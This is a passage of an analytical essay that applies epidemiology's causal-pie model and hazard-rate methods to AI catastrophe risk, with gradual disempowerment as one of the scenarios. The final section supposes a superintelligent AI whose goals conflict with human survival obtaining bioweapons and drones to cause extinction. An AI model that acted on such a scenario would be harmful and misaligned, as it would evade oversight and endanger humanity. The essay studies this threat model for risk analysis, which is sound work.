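A simpler reply is to change what a complete pie guarantees. Kezios and Hayes-Larson (2023), in *Sufficient component cause simulations*, say that the first pie to be completed is responsible for the outcome, even if the person later completes others. On this view, a complete pie guarantees only that the outcome has happened by the time the pie is completed, and this holds for GD3's second pie.

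Levy and Levin (2022), in *An Evolution-Based Model of Causation for Aging-Related Diseases and Intrinsic Mortality*, build a similar rule into a model in which each component has its own arrival time. A pie is complete when its last component arrives, and the disease occurs when the first pie is complete:

time of outcome = the earliest, over all pies, of the latest arrival time among that pie's components.

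Suppose that A arrives in year 1, B in year 6, an attack on the control software in year 8 and a solar storm in year 9. The pie with A, B and the attack is complete in year 8, so the catastrophe comes then. Without A, it would have come in year 9, when the pie with B and the storm is complete. The rule assumes that components stay in place once they arrive. That fits a genetic effect but may not fit B, because a country might retrain its crews in year 7, before the attack. Components that can lapse need an end date as well as a start date.

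In *Author's response to Poole, C. Commentary*, Gatto, Campbell and Schwartz (2010) defend the liver cancer example without directly answering the contradiction. They argue that a simplifying assumption is legitimate if it could be true, or if dropping it would not change the argument, and they treat the absence of recurrence as such an assumption. This is a reasonable defence of a teaching example about cancer. It helps less with extinction, where the absence of recurrence is a fact about the outcome rather than a simplification, so anyone who uses pies for extinction needs one of the repairs. The easiest is to date the catastrophe to the first complete pie, because this leaves the slices unchanged.

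Gatto and Campbell explain that two pies can also be complete at the same moment, when they share a component and it arrives last. If an attack on the control software is the last slice of both the A pie and the B pie, the attack completes both at once. This case violates the no-redundancy assumption behind Lee's bound on how often the joint pie operates.

People are also more likely to complete two pies at some point if the pies share components. In one of Gatto and Campbell's calculations, exposed people complete both pies if they have three separate components, each present in 40% of the population, so 6.4% of them do (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If the pies share a component, so that two components are enough, the figure rises to 16%. Shared components are not unusual. For example, every pie for tonsillitis includes having tonsils. Gatto and colleagues call "no redundancy" an impossible assumption,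 but they mean that nobody completes two pies during a study, which is a stronger assumption than Lee's.

### When the order matters

In the causal-pie model, A and B form the same pie whichever comes first, but crews who are still working when AI systems take over can repair faults before they retire. Suppose that half the worlds with both factors automated first and have a risk of 0.25, while the other half lost their crews first and have a risk of 0.55. The average is still 0.40, but the excess, R11 − R10 − R01, is zero for the worlds that automated first and 0.30 for the others, so all the evidence for a shared pie comes from the worlds that lost their crews first. A government that knew only the average might try to keep human crews forever, even though keeping them for the first few years of automation would cut the average risk in worlds with both factors from 0.40 to 0.25.

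Researchers can include the order of causes in a pie because "B came before A" is a yes-or-no condition. This condition replaces the slices for A and B, since it implies that both factors are present and a pie cannot contain redundant slices.

Accounting for the order of causes is difficult because there are so many possible histories. With five yes-or-no factors, VanderWeele and Richardson's model has 32 potential outcomes for each unit, one for every combination. But five factors can occur in 120 different orders, and if some of them may never occur, there are 326 possible histories. For ten factors, the number rises from 1,024 combinations to almost ten million histories. Even these histories leave out the time between events. If the crews retire ten years after AI systems take over, they have far longer to find faults than if they retire a month after, but the order of events is the same.

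It is often easier to ask why the order matters. Here it matters because of faults that nobody repairs, so a researcher could replace the order with the slice "the grid has serious hidden faults". The order is then one of several influences on whether that slice is in place. But the researcher now has to explain how the faults came about, which means drawing pies for that slice.

### Causes that bring about other causes

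Gatto and Campbell draw the pies for a disease in one tier and the pies for its components in another. Suzuki describes a version for an exposure, an outcome and a mediator, which is a condition that the exposure can cause and that can contribute to the outcome. If neither the exposure nor the mediator ever prevents anything, the mediator has two kinds of pie, one with the exposure and one without it. The outcome has four kinds: with the exposure, with the mediator, with both and with neither.

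In the AI example, B is a natural mediator, since AI control can erode the skills of operators who get no practice. Skills can also disappear for other reasons, such as retirements and cuts to training. The four pies for the outcome are the familiar ones, and together with the two pies for B they give six routes to a catastrophe:

| Why people lost their skills | Pie that causes the catastrophe |
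|---|---|
| AI control eroded them | A and B together |
| AI control eroded them | B alone |
| Other reasons | A and B together |
| Other reasons | B alone |
| Irrelevant | A alone |
| Irrelevant | Neither A nor B |

Keeping AI systems out of the infrastructure blocks every route in which A eroded the skills or is part of the final pie. Regular manual drills that stop AI control from eroding skills block only the top two routes in the table.

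The excess fraction for A also changes. The figure of 62.5% came from removing A while leaving B in place, but if A caused B, removing A would often have removed B as well. Suppose that 20 of every 100 worlds would lose their human skills without AI control and 70 would with it. Suppose also that AI control never preserves skills, and that the four risks are the same whatever caused the loss. Of the 70 worlds with both factors, 50 lost their skills because of A. Without A, those 50 would have had a risk of 0.02 and the other 20 a risk of 0.15, for an average of about 0.057. The excess fraction for A in worlds with both factors is therefore (0.40 − 0.057) / 0.40, or about 86%.

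The same numbers can be used to calculate how much of the harm comes through lost skills. A catastrophe occurs in 4.6 of every 100 worlds without AI control and in 31 with it. If AI control had no effect on skills, the number would be 16. So 11.4 of the additional 26.4 catastrophes do not depend on the erosion of skills, and 15 do. Epidemiologists call those 15 the total indirect effect. They also use a pure indirect effect, which is the increase in catastrophes if skills declined as much as they would under AI control, but without AI control itself. Here that increase is 6.5 per 100 worlds.

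Suzuki prefers the total indirect effect because a nonzero value shows that some routes through lost skills operate, whereas a pure indirect effect above zero shows only that such routes are present. For example, a world might be bound to lose its skills to AI control in year 6 and collapse as a result, yet collapse in year 3 through the A pie. The route through lost skills is present in that world but never operates. This model runs in one direction, from A to B to the catastrophe, so it cannot represent lost skills leading a country to automate even more.

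### When one catastrophe forecloses another

Poole also objected that nobody in the liver cancer study dies of anything else for 12 years. Someone who dies of another cause cannot develop liver cancer later, and an early catastrophe can likewise prevent a later one.

Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki (2026), in *Truncation by death in the sufficient cause framework*, add death to the causal-pie model. They imagine a trial in which some patients with a serious illness receive a treatment, and researchers record a year later whether each patient's quality of life is above some threshold. Patients who have died have no quality of life to record, so their outcome is undefined. The model therefore has one set of pies for survival and another for good quality of life, and every pie in the second set contains survival as a component. With treatment and age as the factors, and no pie that requires the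 absence of either, there are 256 possible combinations of susceptibility.

Comparing the quality of life of survivors in the two groups does not measure the effect of the treatment, even in a randomised trial. Some patients survive only if they are treated, so they appear only among the treated survivors, and the two groups of survivors contain different kinds of people. Gonçalves and colleagues explain that the effect on quality of life is defined only for "always-survivors", the patients who would survive with or without the treatment. Researchers cannot identify these patients without strong assumptions, because they see whether each patient survives with the treatment or without it, but not both.

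The same thing can happen when a decisive catastrophe forecloses an accumulative one. Suppose that the decisive catastrophe is extinction, that it needs A, and that the accumulative catastrophe is a gradual and permanent loss of control over governments. The 100 worlds with B could then divide as follows, with the same totals as before:

| Worlds with B | Without A | With A |
|---|---|---|
| 35 fragile worlds | 10 accumulative catastrophes | 35 decisive catastrophes |
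| 65 robust worlds | 5 accumulative catastrophes | 5 accumulative catastrophes |
| Total catastrophes | 15 | 40 |
| Accumulative catastrophes among worlds that avoid extinction | 15 of 100 (15%) | 5 of 65 (7.7%) |

In the last row, AI control seems to halve the risk of an accumulative catastrophe only because it destroys the fragile worlds before they can lose control gradually. It makes no difference to any of the robust worlds, which are the always-survivors. Counting the extinct worlds as free of that catastrophe makes the error larger, because the comparison becomes 15% against 5%.

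The comparison among survivors would be correct if fragile and robust worlds were equally prone to the accumulative catastrophe. But in the table, 29% of the fragile worlds suffer it without A, against 8% of the robust ones. Fragile worlds seem likely to be more prone to it in reality too, because poor governance would probably make a world vulnerable to both kinds of catastrophe. Estimating the gradual risks of AI only for worlds that escape a sudden disaster is therefore likely to make AI control look safer than it is.

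Which worlds are always-survivors can also depend on other factors. In the trial, some patients would survive with or without the treatment if they were under 60, but not if they were older. Similarly, a world might survive AI control in peaceful times but not during intense rivalry between great powers. As rivalry grows, fewer worlds are always-survivors, the group for which the effect on accumulative catastrophe is defined, so we can learn less from that effect about worlds in general.

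Counting any permanent catastrophe as the outcome avoids the problem, because every world then has a defined result. The comparison becomes 40 against 15, and AI control is clearly harmful. But the analysis no longer shows which catastrophe A causes. This matters because safeguards against a sudden takeover may do little against a gradual loss of control. Gonçalves and colleagues suggest extending their work with a version of the pie model based on the hazard rate of death.

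## Versions of the model built on rates over time

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Unlike the risk at the end of a study, it reflects when each catastrophe happened. Statisticians have rebuilt the causal-pie model on hazard rates, partly to avoid the problem, raised by Poole, that an effect on risk depends on the period studied.

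### How pies become rates

In 2012, Lee proposed measuring the "completion potential" of each type of pie, and *Assessing Causal Mechanistic Interactions* (Lee 2013) expresses completion as a rate. The pies stay the same, but their background factors now arrive at random moments. Chen and Lee (2018) explain in *Attributing diseases to multiple pathways* that if the other components are in place when the background factors arrive, the pie is complete and the outcome occurs. Otherwise, the background factors depart, and the pie cannot be completed until they return. For example, an attack on the control software might do no harm while skilled crews are still at work, but the next one, after the crews have gone, causes the catastrophe.

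Under no redundancy, two pies are never completed at the same moment, so the hazard rate in a group is the sum of the completion rates of the pies open to it. If neither factor ever prevents a catastrophe, there are four kinds of pie, with rates r0 (neither factor), rA, rB and rAB. The hazard rates are then

- with neither factor, h00 = r0;
- with A alone, h10 = r0 + rA;
- with B alone, h01 = r0 + rB;
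- with both, h11 = r0 + rA + rB + rAB.

Everything except the joint pie cancels in the interaction contrast:

h11(t) − h10(t) − h01(t) + h00(t) = rAB(t).

The (t) means the rates may change over time. *Derivations of the bounding formulas*, a supplement to Lee's 2017 paper, gives the same kind of sum for factors with any number of levels.

If A or B can also prevent catastrophes, all nine kinds of pie are possible. The contrast then equals the rate of the pie that needs both A and B, plus the rate of the pie that needs both to be absent, minus the rates of the two pies that need one present and the other absent. A nonzero contrast shows that some pie involves both factors, but not which one. A zero contrast doesn't rule out such pies, since the positive and negative terms could cancel. To show that some pie needs both A and B, researchers can use the stricter condition h11 > h10 + h01, which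 doesn't require monotonicity.

In the running example, the ten-year risks are 0.02 with neither factor, 0.10 with A alone, 0.15 with B alone and 0.40 with both. A hazard rate that adds up to H over a period gives a risk of 1 − e^(−H), so H = −ln(1 − risk). If the rates are constant, the hazard per decade is 0.020 with neither factor, 0.105 with A alone, 0.163 with B alone and 0.511 with both. The stricter condition holds, because 0.511 is more than 0.105 + 0.163. Under monotonicity, subtraction gives the rate of each pie:

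| Pie | Completion rate per decade | Share of catastrophes in worlds with A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0.020 | 4.0% |
| A alone | 0.085 | 16.7% |
| B alone | 0.142 | 27.9% |
| A and B together | 0.263 | 51.5% |

The last column divides each rate by the total, which gives the chance that the pie was completed first. These shares add up to 100% apart from rounding, unlike excess fractions, which came to 137.5% for A and B. The shares also don't measure how many catastrophes removing a component would prevent. Pies containing A cause about 68% of the catastrophes, but removing A would prevent only 62.5% of them within ten years, because in some cases another pie would have been completed before the decade was over.

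### Competing risks

Medical statisticians also add rates when they study competing risks. *An introduction to competing risks in epidemiology* defines these as mutually exclusive events where the occurrence of one alters the probability of the others. For example, a patient might die of cancer or of heart disease, and the overall death rate is the sum of the rates for each cause. The pies can be treated the same way, as competing risks where one is completed first.

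A doctor can usually record what a patient died of, but nobody can see which pie was completed. Researchers therefore have to infer the rates of the pies by comparing groups with different factors. They can do this with an additive hazard model, in which the hazard is the sum of a baseline, a term for A, a term for B and a product term for both. The product term is the interaction contrast, so a regression can test for a joint pie directly. This doesn't work with the more common Cox model, where factors multiply the hazard. In the example, its product term is negative, like that of the multiplicative model for risks, even though the joint pie causes half of the catastrophes.

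Researchers who know only the final risks can still use the idea. Lee's index is

(1 − R10)(1 − R01) / ((1 − R11)(1 − R00)),

which equals 1 if the hazard contrast adds up to zero over the study. In the example it is 0.765 / 0.588, or about 1.30. There is a stricter version without R00, which tests for a pie with both factors. It always succeeds when the excess-risk condition does, because (1 − R10)(1 − R01) is never smaller than 1 − R10 − R01. In the study of age, weight and high blood pressure that Lee later used for bounds, the stricter version gives a P value of 0.0575, against 0.2399 for the risk-based test.

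### A test for long studies

Lin and Lee (2015), in *Testing for Mechanistic Interactions in Long-Term Follow-Up Studies*, developed a test for studies where some people drop out, die of something else or are still healthy when the study ends. Statisticians call such people censored. The test works as follows:

1. Each time someone develops the disease, count how many people in each of the four groups are still being followed and still healthy.
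2. Divide the number of new cases in each group by that count, and combine the four results in the same way as in the interaction contrast.
3. Add up these values over all the times at which someone fell ill, giving more weight to times when every group still has many members.
4. Square the total and divide it by the sum of the squared individual terms. If there is no interaction and there are more than about 30 such times, the result follows a known distribution, the chi-square with one degree of freedom.

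A case in someone with both factors or neither raises the total, and a case in someone with only one factor lowers it.

Lin and Lee compared this test with others in simulated five-year studies with 250 subjects per group and 10,000 runs per scenario. The groups' hazard curves were proportional in some scenarios and crossed in others. When there was no interaction, the new test falsely detected one about 5% of the time, as intended, while the product term in a Cox model did so much more often. When there was an interaction, the new test became more powerful as the study went on. A test based on Lee's index did equally well at first but lost power after three years, when about 80% of subjects had the disease. The ordinary risk-based test had little power at any time and almost none after a year and a half.

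They also applied the test to 137 leukaemia patients who had received bone marrow transplants, 42 of whom relapsed within five years. The two factors were previous infection with cytomegalovirus, a common virus, and treatment with methotrexate, a drug meant to stop the transplanted cells from attacking the patient. Among patients without a previous infection, the risk of relapse was 10% with the drug and 36% without it. Among previously infected patients, the risk was 58% with the drug and 35% without it. The new test gave P = 0.0125, compared with 0.2173 for the ordinary risk-based test.

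However, some of the difference between the two P values arises because the new test covers more kinds of pie. It tests for any pie that involves both factors, whether present or absent, while the risk-based test covers only a pie that contains the virus and the drug together. The evidence is also limited, because only about a dozen patients received the drug without having the virus, and only one of them relapsed.

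### Why a long time horizon hides a shared pie

The choice of horizon matters even more for a catastrophe that becomes likely in the long run. The next table extends the running example, keeping the hazard rates constant.

| | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with neither factor (R00) | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.096 | 0.183 |
| Risk with A alone (R10) | 0.100 | 0.190 | 0.410 | 0.651 |
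| Risk with B alone (R01) | 0.150 | 0.278 | 0.556 | 0.803 |
| Risk with both (R11) | 0.400 | 0.640 | 0.922 | 0.994 |
| R11 − R10 − R01 | +0.15 | +0.17 | −0.04 | −0.46 |
| R11 − R10 − R01 + R00 | +0.17 | +0.21 | +0.05 | −0.28 |
| Cumulative hazard contrast | 0.26 | 0.53 | 1.32 | 2.63 |

The mechanism is the same in every column, and A and B share a pie. But the excess-risk test stops detecting the shared pie after about 45 years, and the weaker test, which assumes monotonicity, stops after about 57. The cumulative hazard contrast keeps growing by 0.26 per decade.

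The risk-based tests fail because R11 cannot rise above 1, while the risks with one factor keep climbing. If the pies are completed independently of each other, a catastrophe within ten years requires both factors in about 18 of every 100 worlds, and either factor alone is enough in only one. Over 100 years, both are required in about 8 worlds, and either alone is enough in 36. The difference between these two response types, 8 − 36 = −28 per 100 worlds, is the −0.28 in the table. By then the A pie and the B pie have had time to be completed in many worlds where the joint pie would have caused a catastrophe much sooner.

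VanderWeele concluded from models with proportional hazards that a causal interaction can disappear over time. Lee replies that this is a feature of the risk scale, and that two researchers who choose different study periods could reach opposite conclusions from the same process. Both are right, because VanderWeele is asking whether a catastrophe by a given year requires both A and B, which depends on the year, while Lee is asking whether some pie contains both, which doesn't.

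The difference also matters for policy, because the risk over a century can make restoring human skills look less useful than it is. Half of the worlds with both factors suffer a catastrophe within about 14 years, compared with about 66 years with A alone and 43 with B alone. Restoring human skills removes B, which cuts the risk over a century from 0.99 to 0.65 and gives the typical world about 50 more years, in which people might find a way to remove A as well.

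Constant rates over a century are only an illustration. Chen and Lee consider constant rates reasonable for studies shorter than about five years, and the dangers of AI control could change much faster than those of smoking. The interaction contrast also works with rates that change.

### When hazard rates mislead

Unlike a risk, a hazard rate at any moment describes only the units that have escaped the outcome so far, and these may differ between groups. A difference between two groups' hazard rates can therefore reflect which units are left in each group as well as the effects of the factors.

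The problem can produce a false interaction. Suppose that half of all worlds are vulnerable only to the A pie and the other half only to the B pie, each with a hazard of 0.3 per decade, and that no pie contains both factors. With A alone, the vulnerable worlds gradually disappear, leaving mostly worlds that A cannot harm, so the hazard falls. With both factors, every world remains vulnerable to one of the pies, so the hazard stays at 0.3. The cumulative contrast is 0.02 after ten years but reaches 1.71 after a century. The risk-based test avoids this error because the risk after a century is 0.95 with both factors and 0.475 with either alone, so the excess is exactly zero.

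Lee argues that assuming no redundancy can replace the stronger assumption that pies are completed independently, but this example has no redundancy and still gives the wrong answer. Assuming independence closes this gap, which also appeared in the lower bound on how often the joint pie operates. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) assumes independence in a pie model where a treatment and an unmeasured cause share no pie and all the background factors are independent. The chance of avoiding the event is then the product of the chances of avoiding it from each group of pies.

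Vulnerabilities could also occur together. Suppose that half of all worlds are vulnerable to both the A pie and the B pie, and the other half to neither. After a century the cumulative contrast is −0.60, even though there is still no pie containing both factors. This would also count as evidence of an interaction under Lin and Lee's test, which squares the total and so ignores its sign. Badly governed worlds are probably vulnerable in several ways, so this second pattern seems more likely for AI catastrophes. If so, a positive contrast would be fairly good evidence of a pie containing both factors, but a negative one would be hard to interpret.

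### Factors that can replace each other

The no-redundancy assumption also rules out the important possibility that the same event completes the A pie and the B pie at once. Tai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptualizing Agonistic Interaction in a Marginal Sufficient Component Cause Model*, call this relationship agonism, a term from pharmacology for drugs that bind to the same receptor and trigger the same response. A unit shows agonism if either factor alone is enough to cause the outcome, and synergism if it needs both. Their model is "marginal" because it draws one simplified pie for each response type, whatever detailed pies lie behind it. It therefore doesn't need the no-redundancy assumption.

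An attack on the control software might be fatal either because no human operators are in the loop (A) or because the operators cannot work without their AI advisers (B). The rate of such attacks counts toward both h10 and h01, but only once toward h11. The interaction contrast therefore equals the rate of synergism minus the rate of agonism. In the running example, a contrast of 0.26 would mean that the joint pie is completed at a rate of at least 0.26 per decade, and more if there is any agonism.

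Tai and colleagues applied the risk-based version to liver cancer in a Taiwanese cohort, with hepatitis B and hepatitis C as the factors. They attributed 30.8% of cases to hepatitis B alone, 20.3% to hepatitis C alone and at least 12.6% to agonism. The agonism figure is exact only if there is no synergism, because the risks determine only the difference between agonism and synergism.

*Stochastic approach for mechanistic interaction under longitudinal studies with noninformative right censoring* (2019), by Lin, Lin and colleagues, presents a version of the model for follow-up data. It treats each pie as a process that unfolds over time and uses the extra information to estimate synergism and agonism separately. In its analysis of hepatitis and liver cancer in Taiwan, the cumulative hazard from agonism was 0.074 (95% confidence interval 0.041 to 0.107), about 3.5 times that from synergism.

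If agonism dominates, curing one infection does little for a patient who has both. If it dominated in the AI example, restoring human skills without changing who controls the infrastructure would leave many worlds just as exposed. A government would need to know whether agonism dominates before choosing which safeguard to restore. A positive contrast would not rule out agonism, since synergism and agonism can both be present.

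### When one factor brings about the other

Lin and Lee's test assumes that each person's factors stay the same throughout the study. This is unrealistic for A and B, because AI control erodes human skills over time. Chen and Lee address this by assigning rates to the pies for a mediator as well as the pies for the disease. They use the same six kinds of pie as Suzuki's version. A study that records the mediator and the disease in exposed and unexposed people provides just enough data to estimate all six rates.

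Chen and Lee illustrate their method with published data on 10,500 unexposed and 6,000 exposed people. The route in which the exposure causes the mediator and then acts together with it accounts for 27.8% of cases. The exposure causes the disease directly in 22.8%, and neither factor is involved in 34.7%. Removing the exposure, which corresponds to keeping AI systems out of the infrastructure, would block routes that account for 62.8% of cases. Stopping it only from causing the mediator, which corresponds to holding regular manual drills, would block 30.0%. Chen and Lee's version, like Suzuki's, leaves out feedback from the mediator to the exposure.

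A second difficulty arises when A also changes a third condition that affects both B and the outcome. For example, AI control (A) might make an economy dependent on AI, which leads companies to dismiss their crews and lose their skills (B), and also makes failures more damaging. If researchers ignore economic dependence, it confounds the effect of lost skills. If they compare only worlds with the same level of dependence, they remove the part of AI control's effect that works through dependence.

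*Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) introduced a method for handling factors that vary over time. Researchers weight each unit by one divided by the probability of the factors it actually had, given its history. Units whose factors were unlikely given their history therefore count for more, which makes up for similar units missing from the group.

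Suppose that half of the worlds with A become economically dependent on AI, and that 80% of the dependent worlds lose their human skills, compared with 20% of the others. With skills lost, the ten-year risk is 0.56 in dependent worlds and 0.24 in the others. With skills intact, it is 0.16 and 0.04. Averaged over all worlds with A, the risk is 0.40 with skills lost and 0.10 with skills intact, as in the running example. But 40 of every 50 worlds that lose their skills are dependent, so the raw risk in worlds without skills is about 0.50. In worlds with intact skills, it is about 0.06. If the risk with B alone is still 0.15, the raw excess is 0.28 instead of the true 0.15.

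Weighting corrects this. Each dependent world that lost its skills counts 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times, and each other world that lost them counts 1 / 0.2 = 5 times. The 40 dependent worlds and the 10 others then count as 50 each, and their weighted average risk is 0.40. The same procedure gives 0.10 for the worlds with intact skills, so the excess returns to 0.15. Researchers can then apply the usual tests for a sufficient-cause interaction to the weighted risks, even though A influences B.

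The method also works for hazard rates. *Simulating longitudinal data from marginal structural models using the additive hazard model* defines a marginal hazard as the hazard the population would have if everyone followed a given treatment history. This hazard can depend on how long the treatment has lasted as well as on whether it is present now, so for AI it could depend on how many years have passed since the last crews left. This partly restores order and duration to the model.

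*Sufficient Cause Interaction for Time-to-event Outcomes* (2019) extends the tests for sufficient cause interaction to data on when events happen, using marginal structural models in continuous time. The method allows for censoring and competing risks, and doesn't require researchers to assume a particular shape for the hazard curves. The worked example is a test of whether intensive blood pressure treatment and statins interact in their effect on deaths from any cause.

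### What the methods need

All of these methods rely on comparing many units. To compute Lin and Lee's contrast at the moment someone falls ill, researchers need people in all four groups who are still healthy and under observation. The test is reliable only with more than about 30 such moments. For permanent catastrophes to whole worlds, researchers would need more than 30 worlds destroyed at different times, with others left to compare. Countries could serve as units for lesser disasters, but a failure in one could spread to its neighbours.

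For each unit, researchers must also know when AI systems took control, when people lost their skills and when the outcome occurred. Weighting requires data on the conditions that influenced those changes too, and it fails if some combination never occurs. If every economically dependent world lost its skills, weighting could not show what would have happened to a dependent world that kept them.

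Finally, censoring has to be independent of the outcome, meaning that the units researchers lose track of would have faced the same hazard as similar units that remain. A patient who moves to another city may satisfy this condition. A country that stops publishing data on its power grid as the grid becomes less stable does not, and neither does a world destroyed by nuclear war, if the rivalry that led to the war had also made that world more vulnerable to an AI catastrophe. Losing the most fragile units would make the estimated hazard too low. If these losses occurred mostly where both factors were present, the contrast could fall to zero even though A and B share a pie.

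## What a pie diagram leaves out of a gradual AI catastrophe

All of these methods need a list of factors before anyone collects data. The running example had only two: AI systems run critical infrastructure (A), and people can no longer run it without AI (B). Several researchers have described in more detail how AI could lead to a catastrophe over many years, and their accounts are a harder test of whether causal pies can describe such a process.

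### Two accounts of a slow catastrophe

Kasirzadeh describes an accumulative catastrophe, in which no single harm from AI threatens civilisation by itself. She illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals hack smart household devices to steal people's identities, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

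In one scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, so a failure in one region can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. This explains why a collapse might be global, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter standard for claims about extinction, requiring an explanation of why intervention, biological survival, adaptation and preservation would all fail.

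Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a process that needs no attack. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without human labour and thinking. AI could remove the need for human labour and thinking, and people would then lose much of their ability to steer these systems. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. If AI systems did most of the work, less money would reach workers and the economy would respond less to what they want.

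States also need people, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them. An ideology that ruined its followers used to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an outside assessment of their paper, accepts this point about culture, because cultures no longer have to keep people economically productive once human labour is obsolete.

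The three systems also reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money to influence laws and public opinion, which lets them replace more workers. Fixing one system can also damage another. For example, if a government taxes AI profits and gives the money to people without jobs, those people regain an income but now depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to end with people unable to command resources or influence outcomes, possibly without enough to live on.

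### Does a gradual catastrophe need a trigger?

Kasirzadeh's scenario has a trigger, and the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe does not. Other researchers disagree about what counts as gradual. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classifies six catastrophic risks on seven dimensions. The paper describes sudden loss of control as involving a single agent and a linear path to harm, and gradual loss of control as involving many agents and a non-linear path, where feedback and unforeseen interactions matter. But Chin's worked pathway for the gradual case is a simple chain in which capable AI systems spread, workers are displaced, and people can no longer afford to survive. It contains none of the feedback that "non-linear" implies.

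Chin uses the flash crash of 6 May 2010 as the historical precedent for gradual loss of control. One very large sell order set off high-speed trading algorithms, and US stock indices fell and recovered in less than half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion in market value. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the same crash as its classic example of a decisive failure, one with an identifiable trigger.

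The two classifications describe different parts of the same history. The crash took minutes, but traders had spent years shifting trading to algorithms. In a causal pie, the sell order is the last slice and the automation of trading is an earlier one. Grey and Segerie would presumably also call Kasirzadeh's perfect storm decisive, because they allow for vulnerability that builds up before the trigger.

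Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, study how harm can build up in individual users without a trigger. Someone might keep asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Every reply may be kind, plausible and within the rules. Over many sessions, though, the chatbot may learn which explanations the person accepts, and the person may find it increasingly hard to consider other explanations. Li and colleagues argue that safety tests overlook such harms, a failure they call trajectory neglect, because the tests look for vivid catastrophes and single bad answers.

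They acknowledge that their evidence for the harms themselves is modest. They cite a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which repeated use of a flattering chatbot affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social contact. They also cite a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, in which the assigned type of chatbot and conversation made no significant difference. People who used the chatbot more did worse, but they chose how much to use it, so heavier use may not have been the cause.

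Personal harms of this kind could feed into the larger process. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that teams of people and AI systems might produce work that departs from human values and still outcompete people working alone. More and more of the economy would then run on such work.

### The perfect storm, slice by slice

Kasirzadeh's scenario is the easiest of these accounts to draw as a causal pie because it has a definite ending. The table covers each part of the scenario separately.

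| Part of the scenario | Possible slice | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The final cyberattack | An attack blacks out grids on three continents | Well: it is a definite event that completes the pie |
| Insecurity | Attackers can get into the grids | Fairly well, though security comes in degrees |
| Economic destabilisation | A long blackout would crash the markets | Only with a cut-off, which depends on how long the blackout lasts |
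| Manipulation and lost trust | People do not believe official instructions | Poorly: each crisis makes distrust worse, and distrust makes each crisis worse |
| Surveillance | Governments monitor most citizens | Poorly: surveillance provokes resistance, which provokes more surveillance |
| Rights infringement | Citizens have lost basic rights | Unclear: no step in the collapse clearly requires it |

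The attack fits the model as the last slice, and the model correctly implies that the attack alone would not have been enough. A society with secure grids or stable markets might have recovered, so governments that can't stop every attack can still prevent the catastrophe by removing another slice.

A pie must be minimal, however, and the scenario doesn't establish that each part is needed. In the scenario, distrust makes it harder to restore order, but Kasirzadeh doesn't say whether a high-trust society would have recovered or only taken longer to collapse. Someone who draws the pie has to decide this and also decide whether rights infringement belongs in it.

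The size of the trigger causes a further difficulty. Kasirzadeh writes that once systems are fragile enough, even a modest disturbance could set off the collapse. Greater fragility can therefore make up for a smaller attack. A sound society might survive an attack on three continents, while a very weak one might not survive an attack on a single country, so what counts as a "large enough" attack depends on the society. Separate pies for small, medium and large attacks, each with its own required level of fragility, would solve this, but adding levels to either scale means drawing more pies.

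### When causes produce each other

The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe is harder to draw. A first attempt might have four slices:

- the economy no longer needs human labour;
- the state no longer depends on its citizens;
- AI systems shape most of culture;
- nobody restores human influence in time.

The first slice, AI displacing much human work and thinking, is plausibly a necessary condition. The argument for gradual disempowerment depends on it, so it belongs in every pie for that outcome. The pie also correctly implies that no AI system has to seek power. Kulveit and colleagues say that people and institutions following their local incentives would be enough.

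But the first three slices cause one another. A state that lives off AI profits has less reason to protect jobs, and the loss of jobs increases its reliance on AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loop similar to the one between A and B. When companies expect AI to take over a task, they stop training people to do it, and the shortage of trained people then makes the switch to AI more necessary. In the tiered pies of Suzuki and of Chen and Lee, A could cause B, but B could not cause more A.

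A modeller can unroll the loop by giving the slices dates. AI control in 2030 reduces skills in 2032, which increases AI control in 2034, and so on. No step is then circular, but each step needs its own set of pies, and the diagram needs a new tier for each turn of the loop.

The causal-pie model also assumes that removing a slice disables the pie. In the example of the government that taxes AI profits, the policy removes one slice (people have no income) but adds another (people depend on a state that doesn't need them). The background factors therefore change in response to the policy, although the model treats them as fixed. An excess fraction for lost income, calculated with everything else held fixed, would overstate how much harm the policy prevents.

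A gradual catastrophe has no obvious moment of completion. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they may struggle to meet basic needs. The first could become the second over decades, so any date for the catastrophe would depend on the cut-off chosen.

### Why a sudden takeover fits better

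The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, treats an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. That matches the assumption that an outcome happens when its pie is complete. In Chin's fictional example, a superintelligent AI creates bioweapons and builds drones, and humanity goes extinct. A pie for this scenario might have four slices: developers build an AI far more capable than people, its goals conflict with human survival, it can obtain the weapons, and nobody stops it in time. Each is close to a yes-or-no condition, and removing any one prevents this particular catastrophe.

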